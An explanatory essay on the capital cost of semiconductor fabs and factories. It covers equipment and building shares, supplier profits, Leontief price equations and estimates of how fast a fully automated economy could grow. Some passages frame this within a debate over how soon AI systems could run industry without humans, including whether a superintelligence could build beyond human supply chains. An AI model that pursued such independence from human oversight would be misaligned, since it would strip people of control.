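# Whether Superhuman Engineering Could Collapse the Capital Cost of Fabs and Factories

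## What fabs and factories cost today

A semiconductor fabrication plant, or fab, makes computer chips on wafers, which are thin silicon discs now usually 300 millimeters across. A leading-edge fab, one that can print the smallest features in current production, costs $20 billion or more. This is its capital cost, the amount the owner spends on buildings and equipment before the plant produces anything. It excludes running costs such as operators' wages, electricity and chemicals.

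### How a fab works

A chip consists of many patterned layers stacked on top of each other. To make a layer, one machine deposits a thin film over the whole wafer and another coats the film with a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography machine projects a pattern onto this coating through a mask, which works like a stencil, and a developer washes away part of the coating. An etching machine then removes the film where the coating was washed away. Other machines implant atoms that change how the silicon conducts, polish the surface flat, clean it and measure the result. The process then repeats for the next layer. The whole sequence takes thousands of steps, according to *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, an essay by an engineer at a Samsung fab in the United States.

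A process tool is a machine that performs one kind of step. Intel's *How a Semiconductor Factory Works* describes a typical fab as having 1,200 process tools and 1,500 pieces of utility equipment on four levels. Fans at the top push filtered air down into the cleanroom, where the tools stand. The level below holds pumps, transformers and power cabinets, and the bottom level holds the main pipes, chillers and compressors. A manager at Bosch's chip plant in Dresden told Silicon Saxony, the region's industry association, that the cleanroom shown in photographs is the tip of the iceberg, with the other 90 percent out of sight.

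Fabs need an environment this elaborate because chip features are so small. Quartz (2026) reports that in the cleanest fabs a cubic meter of air may hold no more than ten virus-sized particles, and that the strictest vibration standard limits floor movement to 3.12 micrometers per second. Because a passing truck can spoil an exposure, designers often drive piles dozens of feet down to bedrock and separate the cleanroom from the rest of the building with joints and springs.

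Yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, affects capital cost because a defective chip uses as much machine time as a good one. A fab with a 45 percent yield needs twice as much plant per working chip as one with a 90 percent yield. The gap between real companies may be almost that wide. *The Silicon Leash*, an essay by dnhkng on AI and the chip supply, cites 2025 yields above 90 percent for the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and around 50 percent for Samsung on the same generation of chips, with the same lithography machines. Chipmakers guard their yields closely, so these figures are uncertain.

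Wafer cycle time, the time a wafer takes to pass through all the steps, can be months in a leading-edge fab. An engineer who changes a setting near the start of the process may have to wait that long to learn how the change affected the finished chip.

An ordinary factory has looser requirements than a fab. A car plant welds, paints and bolts together parts that mostly arrive finished from suppliers, and a car passes down the line in a day or two. A worker can replace a door that does not fit, but nobody can remove a bad layer from the middle of a chip. A car plant also does not need air as clean as a hospital's, let alone a thousand times cleaner, or a floor that hardly moves. Its building is a large shed with good cranes, and its machines are mostly presses, robots and conveyors that many firms know how to make.

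### The bill for a leading-edge fab

Process tools account for 70 to 80 percent of the capital cost of a modern fab and the building for the other 20 to 30 percent, according to Quartz's summary of a commonly cited analysis in the newsletter Construction Physics. Services, mainly air handling, exhaust and ultrapure water, make up close to two-thirds of the building's cost, compared with under 20 percent for a single-family house.

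Industry forecasts also show most fab spending going to equipment. In the third-quarter edition of its *300mm Fab Outlook Report* (2026), SEMI, the chip equipment makers' trade association, forecasts that fabs for 300-millimeter wafers will spend $149 billion on equipment in 2026. It expects them to spend another $47.5 billion on construction, according to Evertiq's *300mm fab equipment spending set to reach $227 billion by 2029* (2026), which makes the split 76% equipment and 24% construction. These figures cover one year's spending worldwide, and some of the buildings under construction in 2026 will not get their tools until 2027 or 2028, so the split for any one fab may differ.

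Fab builders give similar shares. In Exyte's *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction*, Herbert Blaschitz, an executive at the company, puts equipment at over 80 percent of the total cost. At a symposium covered by Semiconductor Digest, he described a large new fab that costs more than $20 billion, including $4 to 6 billion for the facility, and has 2,000 process tools in a 40,000-square-meter cleanroom. Dividing the cost excluding the facility by the number of tools gives an average of $7 to 8 million per tool, including connections and installation.

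No single kind of machine accounts for most of the cost. Although the newest EUV scanner sells for about $380 million, lithography makes up only about a fifth of the cost of the whole plant, which in some fabs is as much as the building. Etching and deposition tools together cost more, an estimated 40 to 50 percent of equipment spending. For a $20 billion fab, these shares give roughly the following costs.

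| Part of the fab | Share of capital cost | On a $20 billion fab |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography tools | about 20% | $4 billion |
| Etching and deposition tools | 28–40% | $5.6–8 billion |
| All other process tools | 15–28% | $3–5.6 billion |
| Air, exhaust, water and other services | 13–20% | $2.7–4 billion |
| Structure and the rest of the building | 7–10% | $1.3–2 billion |

The bottom row covers most of what people picture when they think of building a factory, including large quantities of material. Semiconductor Digest lists 83,000 tons of reinforcing steel and 785,000 cubic yards of concrete. But if the concrete and steel were free, the owner of a $20 billion fab would save at most a tenth of the price.

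The split between construction and equipment costs varies by location. Samsung's plant in Taylor, Texas has a budget of at least $17 billion, with $6 billion (35 percent) for construction and $11 billion for machinery. Blaschitz told the symposium that a fab in the West costs twice as much to build as one in Taiwan and takes about twice as long. Going from design and permits to first wafers takes 38 months in the United States and about 20 in Taiwan. Exyte gives a more cautious figure of at least 50 percent for the extra construction cost, but puts the premium on the complete fab at about 20 percent, since the tools cost much the same everywhere.

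This comparison suggests how much skill can lower construction costs. Blaschitz attributes much of Taiwan's advantage to experience, and mentions that Taiwanese drawings leave out half the detail a Western contractor would need, because the crews do the same work every day. Regulation and wages also play a part. But even if skill explained the whole difference, it would have halved only the cost of the building, which is the smaller part of the total. Making fabs radically cheaper requires spending less on the machines.

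### Cost per unit of output

Headline totals are hard to compare because they cover plants of very different sizes. TSMC has committed $165 billion to its Arizona site, but that covers six fabs, two packaging plants and a research center, so the fabs average at most $27.5 billion each. Elon Musk's proposed chip complex in Texas is priced at $119 billion. A typical fab costs about $10 billion, according to Intel's primer.

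Plants of different sizes can be compared by capital intensity, which is a plant's capital cost divided by its annual production capacity. In December 2022, TSMC estimated that its Arizona project, then two fabs, would cost about $40 billion and have a capacity of over 600,000 wafers a year. The company's joint venture in Dresden, which will make older generations of chips for cars and industrial equipment, has a budget of more than €10 billion and a planned capacity of 480,000 wafers a year. By comparison, Hyundai announced $7.6 billion for an electric car plant near Savannah, Georgia, with an initial capacity of 300,000 vehicles a year.

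| Plant | Announced capital cost | Yearly capacity | Capital intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, first two fabs (2022 plan) | $40 billion | 600,000 wafers | about $67,000 per yearly wafer |
| TSMC joint venture, Dresden | €10 billion | 480,000 wafers | about €21,000 per yearly wafer |
| Hyundai, Georgia | $7.6 billion | 300,000 cars | about $25,000 per yearly car |

Fabs and car plants are easier to compare by capital cost per dollar of yearly sales. Advanced wafers sell for between $15,000 and $20,000 each, so the Arizona fabs need between three and five dollars of plant for every dollar of yearly sales. Hyundai's plant needs about 60 cents if its cars sell for $40,000 each. Part of the gap exists because suppliers make most of the car, and Hyundai's $7.6 billion does not include their factories. Still, a chip plant needs several times more capital for its revenue than a car plant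 does, which is why people who worry about the cost of an industrial base usually start with chips.

The cost of a fab also depends on the chips it makes. Going by the Dresden figure, a fab for older chips costs about a third as much per wafer as a leading-edge fab. But each of its wafers holds far fewer transistors, so it is poor value for anyone who wants computing power in bulk.

### Why fabs became so expensive

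A fab cost about $4 million in the early 1970s and around $14 billion by 2015, doubling roughly every four years, a trend the industry calls Rock's Law. Costs have kept rising since then, but more slowly. A single fab now costs between $20 billion and $30 billion, and would cost over $90 billion if the earlier pace had continued. TSMC's $165 billion investment in Arizona covers nine facilities, so it can't be compared directly with the cost of a single plant, although Quartz presents it as a continuation of the trend. Silicon Saxony's figures, about €1.5 billion for a fab in the mid-1990s and up to €20 billion for a recent one, also imply slower growth, with costs doubling about every seven years. None of these figures is adjusted for inflation, and fabs have become larger as well as harder to build.

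Fabs have become more expensive mainly because transistors have shrunk. A spokeswoman for the chipmaker GlobalFoundries explained to Silicon Saxony that smaller features need more precise machines, more masks and more passes through the line. Chipmakers accepted the higher price of each new generation because output rose even faster.

By a rough calculation, the capital cost of a fab per transistor produced has fallen more than 3,000-fold since 1971. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had 2,300 transistors on 12 square millimeters of silicon. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, has 80 billion on 814 square millimeters, so density rose about 500,000-fold. Wafers grew from 50 to 300 millimeters across, which multiplies their area by 36. One wafer today therefore holds about 18 million times as many transistors as one did in 1971, while the price of a fab has risen about 5,000-fold.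 This calculation assumes that a modern fab processes only as many wafers a year as a 1971 fab did. It processes many more, so the actual fall in cost per transistor is larger.

Over the past fifty years, the capital cost of a fab has risen while the capital cost of computing has fallen. Anyone who argues from the price of a fab should say which of the two they mean.

### The argument from cost

These prices have become part of a debate about how hard it would be for AI systems to become self-sufficient. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, writes in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* that self-sufficient AI systems would have to run the mines, power plants, factories and fabs, and the robots that operate them, well enough to keep growing in number without any human labor. One common view is that building this industrial base would cost far too much.

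dnhkng gives a full version of this answer. A superintelligence would depend on the human chip industry for at least 10 to 20 years, the essay argues, because advanced chips need fabs that cost $20 to 40 billion each and take three to five years to build, and those fabs need scanners that only the Dutch company ASML makes, which in turn depend on thousands of suppliers. Price is only one strand here. The essay also leans on build times, and on unwritten know-how among engineers who might refuse to cooperate.

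Building a plant takes money, physical resources and time, and these can change independently. Twenty billion dollars is what a buyer pays to firms that already own factories and employ trained people, so it includes their wages and profits. A builder who didn't have to pay those might spend much less. If nobody would sell to the builder, the total might be much higher, because the builder would also need to build the toolmakers' factories. The number of months construction takes can't be worked out directly from the price.

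How far capital costs could fall depends on how capable the AI is, and writers on the subject assume quite different systems. Three assumptions cover most of the literature.

The most modest case is an AI that matches human workers and costs very little to run. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) assumes AI that can do human cognitive work, which leads to large numbers of robots. Using standard data on US industry, Binder concludes that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. *AI industrial takeoff*, the technical series behind this estimate, explains that once labor is automated, growth depends on how fast physical capital can reproduce itself. The estimate does not require better machines than those now on sale.

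The Samsung engineer assumes a larger speedup in *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, with AI doing all digital office work at ten times human speed, so that design, planning and data analysis are no longer constraints. Even with capable humanoid robots, the engineer expects growth in the world's chip capacity to rise only from 7 percent a year to about 9 over the next two or three years, but admits that this number is a guess. The scenario makes planning and improvement much faster while leaving the machines and processes largely unchanged.

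The boldest assumption is a superintelligent builder, meaning an AI system, or a population of them, much better than the best human engineers at designing and running industry. Both dnhkng and If Anyone Builds It's *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization before it could be dangerous?* consider this case, but they reach opposite conclusions. The latter argues that humans started with nothing and built an industrial civilization, so a superintelligence that starts with our factories, robots and laboratories should find the next step fairly easy. The two differ mainly over what such a builder would have to build. According to dnhkng, the chip supply chain "can't be designed around", so any newcomer faces its price and delays. In the other view, today's plants are only the AI's first tools, and what it builds with them need not resemble a $20 billion fab.

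## Wages, profits and overhead in the price of machinery

The steel, glass and silicon in a $20 billion fab are worth less than $20 billion. The chipmaker's money goes to other firms, each of which keeps some for its workers, its owners and the tax authorities and pays the rest to its own suppliers, who do the same. Following these payments back to the mines and oil wells divides the whole price into wages, profit and interest, taxes, and resource rents, which are what the owner of a mine or a site charges for access to it. Materials are not a separate item in this breakdown, because their price is itself made up of these payments.

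A machine's price can therefore change a great deal while the machine stays the same. How much the price would change for a builder with unlimited skilled labor depends on how much of it goes to each of these payments.

### The price equation

The economist Wassily Leontief worked out how to do this tracing in the 1930s. Suppose that every industry makes one good. The price of good i then equals the cost of the goods that go into it plus what the industry pays out itself:

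pᵢ = a₁ᵢp₁ + a₂ᵢp₂ + … + aₙᵢpₙ + vᵢ

Here pᵢ is the price of one unit of good i, and a₁ᵢ is the amount of good 1 that industry i uses up in making that unit, and so on for all n goods. The last term, vᵢ, is the value added per unit, meaning wages, profit, interest, taxes and rents. Each industry has one such equation. Together they read p = Aᵀp + v, and solving for the prices gives

p = (I − Aᵀ)⁻¹v

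In this formula p is the list of all prices and v the list of all value added. A is the input-output table, in which each column is one industry's recipe, and Aᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped. I is the identity matrix, which plays the part of the number 1, and the exponent −1 stands for matrix inversion, the counterpart of division. The formula is easier to read as a sum:

p = v + Aᵀv + (Aᵀ)²v + (Aᵀ)³v + …

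The first term is the value added by the firm that sells the machine, the second by its direct suppliers, the third by their suppliers, and so on. The terms shrink because every firm keeps part of what it receives.

Input-output tables count only what an industry uses up within the year, so a lathe that lasts fifteen years does not appear in A. Its cost appears in v as depreciation, the value that equipment loses each year. One can break down the lathe's price like any other by adding to A the fraction of each machine that wears out per unit of output.

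*Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit*, by an engineer who works on AI systems, makes the same argument without matrices, using medical MRI scanners as the example. These scanners often cost over $1 million, largely because making the superconducting magnet takes specialized equipment. That equipment is expensive because its makers have to recover the cost of a lot of skilled labor from a few sales. The engineer got this breakdown from an AI model and does not trust its exact figures, but the reasoning fits chip tools at least as well. ASML's *Financial performance* lists only 48 EUV scanners for all of 2025.

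### A $20 billion fab through two tiers of suppliers

Toolmakers' published accounts show where the money paid for their machines goes first. The table compares ASML in 2025 with Applied Materials (2026), an American maker of deposition, etching and other tools, over the nine months to late July 2026.

| Share of sales | ASML | Applied Materials |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of making the products | 47.2% | 50.2% |
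| Research and development | 14.4% | 12.7% |
| Selling and administration | 3.9% | 5.1% |
| Legal settlement and restructuring | none listed | 1.1% |
| Operating profit | 34.6% | 30.9% |

New machines probably carry more profit than this, because the company totals include servicing, which is less profitable. In fiscal 2025 Applied Materials had a gross margin (what is left after production costs) of 54.2% on chip tools but only 33.4% on services, according to *Industry Segment Operations*, a note to its accounts. At ASML the gap is small, 53.5% against 50.9%. ASML also reports that its most expensive machines, the new EXE line of EUV scanners, lower its average margin.

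Suppose a fab has $15 billion of tools and a $5 billion building. If the toolmakers resemble these two companies, they keep about a third of the $15 billion as operating profit and spend about another 18% on research, sales and administration, which is mostly salaries. That leaves $7.3 billion for making the tools. Suppose also that about four-fifths of this goes to outside suppliers (ASML has 5,100, according to its *2025 Annual Report*). The remaining fifth is treated here as wages, although some of it pays for the toolmakers' own plant.

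The other shares are also assumptions. The building contractors spend 40% on wages, keep 10%, and spend 50% on steel, pipes, pumps and air handlers. Firms in the second tier pay 35% in wages and 50% to their own suppliers, and the remaining 15% goes to profit, interest, taxes and rents.

| | Wages | Profit, interest, taxes, rents | Passed on to suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolmakers ($15 billion) | $4.2 billion | $5.0 billion | $5.8 billion |
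| Building contractors ($5 billion) | $2.0 billion | $0.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Second tier ($8.3 billion) | $2.9 billion | $1.2 billion | $4.2 billion |
| Total after two tiers | $9.1 billion | $6.7 billion | $4.2 billion |

If all the firms further back in the supply chain divide their income as the second tier does, the $20 billion splits into about $12 billion for wages and $8 billion for everything else. If the suppliers paid out as much in profit, taxes and rents as in wages, the final split would be close to even. The toolmakers' operating profit, which is based on published accounts rather than these guesses, makes up a quarter of the price of the fab.

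### Free labor and self-supply

A builder that pays no wages but still buys its tools saves little. It saves $2 billion in construction-site wages, and another $0.5 billion if it acts as its own contractor, but the fab still costs $17.5 billion. Most of the $12 billion in wages is included in the prices other firms charge, and those firms need not pass on any saving. If ASML could staff its factories with free robots, its costs would fall, but the price of an EUV scanner could stay the same because customers have nowhere else to buy one. Competition would lower the price, as would a customer able to make the machine itself.

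A builder that makes the tools with ordinary paid staff avoids $5 billion of profit but has to design them itself. The overhead in a tool's price covers only a small fraction of the design cost, because toolmakers recover that cost from many customers. ASML spent €4.7 billion on research and development in 2025, when it sold 327 lithography systems, and Applied Materials spent $3.1 billion in nine months. A newcomer that wanted tools for a single fab would have to fund years of such work alone, which helps explain why even very rich chipmakers buy their tools.

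The two savings therefore depend on each other. If engineers cost nothing, design costs shrink to computing, prototypes and experiments, but a supplier could keep that gain as profit unless the builder makes its own tools.

Some of the profit would remain a real cost. ASML's income tax came to 6.2% of sales, and a builder under the same government would owe tax too. The builder would also have to invest in toolmaking plant, although ASML's own investment is modest. Its purchases of property, plant and equipment in 2025 came to 4.8% of sales, about a seventh of its operating profit.

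Getting rid of profit also frees no physical resources. The builder needs less money, but it needs as much steel, floor space and machine time as before.

### The same fab in Taiwan and the United States

Herbert Blaschitz of Exyte estimates that a Western fab costs twice as much to build as a Taiwanese one and takes about twice as long. Both need roughly the same concrete, pipework and clean air, so half the price of the Western building, or $2.5 billion in the example above, pays for something other than its physical contents.

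McKinsey's *Semiconductor fabs*, an article on American construction, lists several likely causes. Few American builders have experience with fabs, because the country had gone more than 20 years without building them on a large scale. Fab projects also compete with housing and other sectors for electricians. Mechanical and electrical systems arrive late even when owners order them well ahead. Some contractors bid higher in case prices rise. Owners who buy equipment directly can avoid part of the contractors' overhead and margin. On one recent fab, a central system for tracking progress and risks helped cut eight weeks from the schedule, which would be about 5 percent of the 38 months that Blaschitz gives for an American fab.

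A very capable AI with skilled crews could plausibly fix most of these problems using existing technology. Permits are harder to fix because the builder doesn't control the official who reviews the application. An AI can write a faultless application in minutes, but even free labor for the builder doesn't shorten the review. The comparison doesn't measure how much of the gap comes from permits, organization, or lower Taiwanese wages. Only the organizational part is evidence about what better engineering and management could do.

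*The industrial explosion*, an essay from the research group Forethought, offers a rough guess that AI direction could double output by bringing average manual workers closer to the best ones, and that better-run organizations could triple it. The Taiwanese figures make gains of about that size believable for construction but not for the tools.

### Improvements along the supply chain

A well-managed building site improves one tier of the supply chain. An AI that worked in every tier would lower prices further, because each firm would have cheaper inputs as well as better methods. McNerney, Savoie and colleagues (2018), in *How production networks amplify economic growth*, measured how much this matters. They start from the price equation, leave out markups, and derive how prices change over time:

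rᵢ = −γᵢ + a₁ᵢr₁ + a₂ᵢr₂ + … + aₙᵢrₙ

In this version rᵢ is the yearly rate of change in the price of good i, γᵢ is the industry's own productivity growth, and the a's are the shares of its spending that go to each input. Suppose a parts maker that buys only labor improves by 2 percent a year, and a toolmaker that buys only those parts improves by 3 percent. The price of the tool then falls by about 5 percent a year.

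If every industry improved at the same rate γ, the price of each good would fall at γ times its output multiplier. The multiplier comes from the same inverse matrix as before, with a column of ones in place of v, and equals the average length of the production chains behind the good. Manufactured goods tend to have longer chains than services. If spending shares stayed constant, doubling productivity in every industry would cut the price of a good with a multiplier of 3 to an eighth.

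McNerney and colleagues tested the idea on 1,400 industries, 35 in each of 40 countries. Industries' own improvements lowered their prices by 1.06 percent a year on average, and cheaper inputs lowered them by another 1.65 percent. In 64 percent of the industries, cheaper inputs lowered prices more than the industry's own improvements. On these averages, a company that improved only its own operations would have lowered its prices about two-fifths as much as if its suppliers had improved too.

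Two features of the study limit how directly it applies to chip tools. It measures prices relative to wages, so a falling price means that a good takes fewer hours of labor to buy, and this measure stops working if labor is free. It also assumes that firms charge what a product costs to make. A toolmaker that keeps a third of its sales as profit charges more than that, and it could keep the savings from cheaper parts for years. The assumption is much more realistic for a builder that owns its whole supply chain.

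### What remains if wages vanish

If a builder has free labor, makes everything itself, and pays no taxes or rents, every entry in v is zero and the price equation gives a price of zero for everything. Zero prices are no use for planning, since the fab still takes steel, power and months of machine time. A more useful measure is how much of its output an industrial base must set aside to build a copy of itself.

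Damon Binder answers this in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, whose first part came out in revised form in May 2026. The calculation uses US data on 398 sectors and assumes that AI replaces all human labor while production methods stay as they are. If an economy consumes nothing and exports nothing, its output has three uses:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x is the list of what each sector produces in a year. The first term on the right, Ax, is what production uses up. The second, Dx, replaces worn-out equipment. B lists the machines and buildings each sector needs per unit of yearly output, which is its capital intensity broken down by type of good. The third term, gBx, is therefore the new plant required when everything grows at rate g. Only one value of g lets every sector produce a positive amount. This is the maximum growth rate, or Von Neumann rate. Its reciprocal, 1/g, is the number of years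 of net output needed to reproduce the whole capital stock.

The main version of the calculation still includes a small cost for labor, because robots and computers have to replace the workers. Binder prices a humanoid robot body at $30,000. Working nearly around the clock, it does about $260,000 of work a year at $30 an hour, so it pays for itself in six weeks. To replace the workers' thinking, Binder uses a server with eight AI chips, which costs $425,000 including its share of a data center. The server performs about 30 quadrillion operations a second, while a commonly cited estimate by Joe Carlsmith puts the human brain at about one quadrillion. Since the server can run all 8,760 hours of the year and a person works only 2,000, one server replaces more than a hundred people.

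The result also depends on how many hours a week the machines run. The table gives the maximum annual growth rate for four cases. In the "emergency" case, all plants work around the clock, as in a wartime mobilization, but still stop for maintenance and tool changes.

| Use of existing plant | Free labor | Robots and computers at central cost | Robots and computers ten times as costly | Central cost, with dearer resources and construction lags |
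|---|---|---|---|---|
| As today | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Full production on existing shifts | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| Emergency | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| All 168 hours of the week | 1.38 | 1.26 | 0.69 | 0.95 |

At the emergency growth rate of 0.79 a year, the economy doubles in 0.88 years, and its capital stock costs as much as about 15 months of its net output. For comparison, South Korea's capital stock grew by about 13 percent a year at the peak of its boom, according to *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit*.

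Making robots and computers ten times as costly slows growth more than Binder's summary suggests. In a later article for general readers, Binder writes that a tenfold increase would not significantly affect growth. In the technical version, the same increase cuts the emergency rate by more than 40 percent and stretches the doubling time from 0.88 to 1.5 years, though growth is still extremely fast. Carlsmith's range for the brain covers four orders of magnitude, so computing could be more than ten times as costly.

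The last column of the table adds physical obstacles. Binder doubles the capital needed for mining, which also stands in for the cost of replacing fossil fuels. He also assumes that buildings tie up resources for an average of six months before they are useful, and equipment for one month. Delay costs far more in a fast-growing economy than in today's. At an interest rate of 5 percent, a two-year wait adds about 10 percent to the cost of capital, but in an economy growing at 0.8 a year, the same resources could have more than doubled in that time. Even so, a two-year lag on all buildings lowers the emergency rate only to 0.49.

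These figures are for an economy that reinvests everything. If people consumed as much as is optimal in a standard economic model of saving, the emergency rate with resource costs and lags would be 0.32, and the economy would double in 2.2 years.

The fastest-growing economy also has a very different mix of industries from today's. Construction rises from 4.7 to 19.5 percent of output, machinery from 1.1 to 17.1 percent, and primary metals from 0.6 to 6.7 percent. Binder estimates that this shift would take several years. On the other hand, the 2017 production methods include costs that exist only because people do the work, such as driver cabs and staff lunches. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* removes these costs, which speeds up growth.

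The economists Trammell and Korinek reach a similar conclusion from theory, finding that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth even without automating research. A forum user who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse 2026), an interview with Binder, thought the calculation shows that such an explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. That seems fair, and a calculation of what is possible suits the question of capital cost, which is about what a capable builder could do.

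### Counting goods instead of dollars

Binder measures physical output because dollar totals would be misleading during the explosion. When machines make everything, including more machines, goods become exponentially cheaper, so a total in dollars might barely change while the number of factories doubled. Military power and material abundance also depend on physical output. The tables record purchases in dollars, but in enough detail to track the underlying tons and kilowatt-hours closely. In 1945 Leontief projected how much steel the United States would need in 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points, which gives some grounds for trusting the method.

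Supplier profits also don't affect the result. Suppose scanners had their own sector and ASML doubled its price. Each fab would seem to need twice as many dollars of scanners, but each scanner factory would also seem to produce twice as many dollars of output. These changes cancel, so the maximum growth rate, g, stays the same. It therefore measures capital cost without markups, whereas the $20 billion price of a fab includes them.

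Prices would still have meaning in such an economy. If labor is free and the only other cost is the use of capital, the price equation has a sensible solution only when the rate of profit equals the maximum growth rate. A builder would judge every project against that return, about 79 percent a year, so slow construction would be very expensive even with no wages to pay.

### Chips inside larger sectors

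The markups cancel only if each sector makes one good, but real sectors make many. The problem is worst in the capital data, which the US government publishes for only about 70 broad industries. Each of the 398 sectors takes its capital intensity from its broad industry. For chips, that industry also includes makers of computers, phones and measuring instruments. A leading-edge fab needs far more plant per dollar of yearly sales than a factory that assembles computers, and averaging the two hides the difference.

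Readers of Binder's post objected that chips might limit growth before anything else does. Chipmaking is complicated and has long lead times, and it is far from obvious that extra spending could double leading-edge production every year. Binder, posting as djbinder, replied that the calculation estimates how fast an economy could grow with today's technology once its industries are in the right proportions, not how fast it could grow from its current state. Binder argued that chips are a small part of the capital stock in such an economy, even on pessimistic assumptions about their cost, and that a larger chip sector can make up for longer lead times. But Binder had not looked into chips in detail and accepted that a larger sector could contain a hidden bottleneck. Binder also assumes that AI needs about as much computing as a brain. If it needs a thousand times as much, Binder expects a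 strong drag on growth until the cost of running AI falls.

The reply is convincing on cost. In the fastest-growing economy, data centers account for only 0.5 percent of output and electronics for 6.4 percent. The tenfold case also already allows for ten times as much computing per worker.

The argument is weaker on time. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, the Samsung engineer's essay, gives lead times of 12 to 18 months for EUV scanners and argues that ASML's component suppliers have their own manufacturing limits, which free engineering does not remove. An economy that doubles every 0.88 years grows more than threefold in 18 months, so chipmakers would have to order over three times as many scanners as they need when they place the order. A larger toolmaking sector could fill those orders, but it would have to be built first. ASML sold 44 EUV systems in 2024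 and 48 in 2025. If sales then doubled every year, they would reach 384 in 2028.

Whether free labor helps depends on what is scarce. Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, found that a shortage of skilled people would limit how far AI chip manufacturing can grow by 2034. Capable AI would ease that shortage, but it would do less for a shortage of precision parts whose makers need new machines before they can expand.

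Jones and Tonetti generalize the worry in an economic model of "weak links", in which the slowest-improving tasks hold back total output however fast the others improve. Binder answers this kind of objection by arguing that automation frees people to do whatever it can't yet do. If humans still had to perform one task in twenty, they could all move to that task, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. This argument works for tasks that many people can learn, but less well for parts that depend on scarce equipment and years of practice.

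Binder thought giving chips their own capital data would be easy. Until someone does that and adds the toolmakers' actual lead times, the 0.79 figure is better evidence about steelworks and machine shops than about fabs.

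## Plants built without workers and for shorter lives

Binder's estimate that a fully automated economy could grow at a rate of 0.79 a year assumes that robots take over the jobs in plants laid out for people. Engineers designed those plants when labor was expensive and financing cost about 5 percent a year. In a robot economy, labor costs little, but capital is scarce because any machine could be used to build more machines. Binder therefore considers today's methods a poor fit for it.

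The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how much faster the economy could grow if builders redesigned plants for the new prices. It uses only methods that industry uses now or used in the past. It starts from a growth rate of 0.68 a year rather than 0.79, because Binder now gives each industry its own delays, shortened to the fastest that anyone has demonstrated. He then makes four changes.

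### Removing what serves the workers

Firms pay for lunches, managers' offices and driver cabs only because people work for them. Binder went through every row of the input-output table, and of the matching table of buildings and equipment, and removed the goods that serve only people.

Some goods serve both production and workers. A process building has bathrooms, locker rooms and a parking lot, and an excavator has a seat and a dashboard. Binder removes 10 percent of the spending on these goods, which is a rough guess. Spending on accountants and lawyers is harder to sort. A firm run by AI still has to audit its books and decide where to invest, but it has no payroll or employment disputes. Binder removes part of this spending too, and calls the fraction crude.

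These cuts raise the growth rate from 0.68 to 0.88 a year. Binder trusts this change more than the other three, since it is usually obvious whether a building exists for people. But most of the saving comes from offices and commercial buildings, owned or rented, and from management and administrative services. The economy as a whole gains much more than the owner of a single factory, who saves perhaps a tenth of the building.

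### Bringing average plants up to the best

According to US labor statistics, a manufacturing plant that is more productive than 90 percent of plants in its industry gets roughly 50 percent more output from the same inputs than the industry's average plant.

An AI could not close the whole productivity gap between plants. Some plants look productive only because they charge more or have a better location, and some of the gap is measurement error. Binder relies on a 2019 study by Bloom and colleagues, who traced about a third of the gap to management, research, computing and workers' education, all of which a capable AI could supply everywhere. Closing that third would give about 12 percent more output from the same inputs in manufacturing, and Binder assumes 10 percent in other industries.

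Once labor is almost free, better plants raise growth much more by saving machines and materials than by needing fewer workers. Nobody has directly measured how the plants' advantage divides between the two, so Binder assumes that half of it saves only labor and the other half saves all inputs equally. Under that assumption, the plants save about 6 percent on machines and materials, and the growth rate rises only modestly.

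### Cheaper equipment that wears out sooner

At an interest rate of 5 percent a year, a machine that lasts thirty years is usually worth its higher price. If the economy doubles every year, it grows a billionfold in that time, and the machine is a negligible part of the capital stock for nearly all of its life. The builder would do better to spend less on each machine and build more of them.

Suppose that a machine costs $1 million and lasts 15 years, and that a lighter version costs 40 percent less and lasts a third as long. To compare them, an accountant turns each price into equal yearly payments that also cover what the money could have earned elsewhere:

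yearly cost = P × r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

Here P is the price, r the yearly cost of capital and n the life in years.

| Yearly cost of capital | $1 million machine, 15 years | $600,000 machine, 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $96,000 | $139,000 |
| 100% | $1,000,000 | $619,000 |

At 5 percent the lighter machine costs 44 percent more a year, and at 100 percent it costs 38 percent less. This is because a builder whose purchases double every year buys 32 times as many machines in year five as today, so replacing today's machines adds only about 3 percent to that year's purchases.

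The two machines cost the same when the cost of capital is about 17 percent a year. A company that borrows at 10 percent should still buy the durable one, even if its designers are superhuman. The shorter-lived machine saves money only for a builder that can earn much higher returns elsewhere, which in practice means one whose whole industrial base is growing very fast. Forethought's summary of an interview with Binder describes the result as cheap, disposable infrastructure, and Binder later applies the idea to solar panels meant to last a single year.

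To estimate the effect on the whole economy, Binder needs to know how much faster goods wear out when designers make them cheaper. He assumes today's designs are the best possible at a 5 percent interest rate, so making a building slightly cheaper would neither save nor lose money overall. Spending 1 percent less on the building saves yearly interest equal to 0.05 percent of its price, so the extra wear must cost the same amount. For a building that loses 3.3 percent of its value each year, this means yearly wear rises by about 1.5 percent.

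This rule works for designs close to today's but gives absurd results for large changes. A foundation has to carry its load, a cable has to carry its current and a furnace lining has to survive the heat, however short a life the owner wants. Binder therefore sets a limit for each kind of good. These limits are estimates that aren't based on measurements. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, made them by listing the main components of each good and judging which had room for redesign.

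With those limits alone, the growth rate rises from 0.68 to a little under 0.85 a year. About half the gain comes from buildings and other structures, and less than a third from vehicles and machinery. Binder is unsure whether builders could reach the limits, though he thinks a uniform cut of 10 percent is probably too cautious.

The wear rates are another weakness. *The AI Industrial Explosion* takes them from official statistics, which are based on the age at which firms retire their assets. Firms often scrap working machines because better ones have come out, so the statistics are limited evidence of how long a flimsier machine would run.

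### More labor and less machinery

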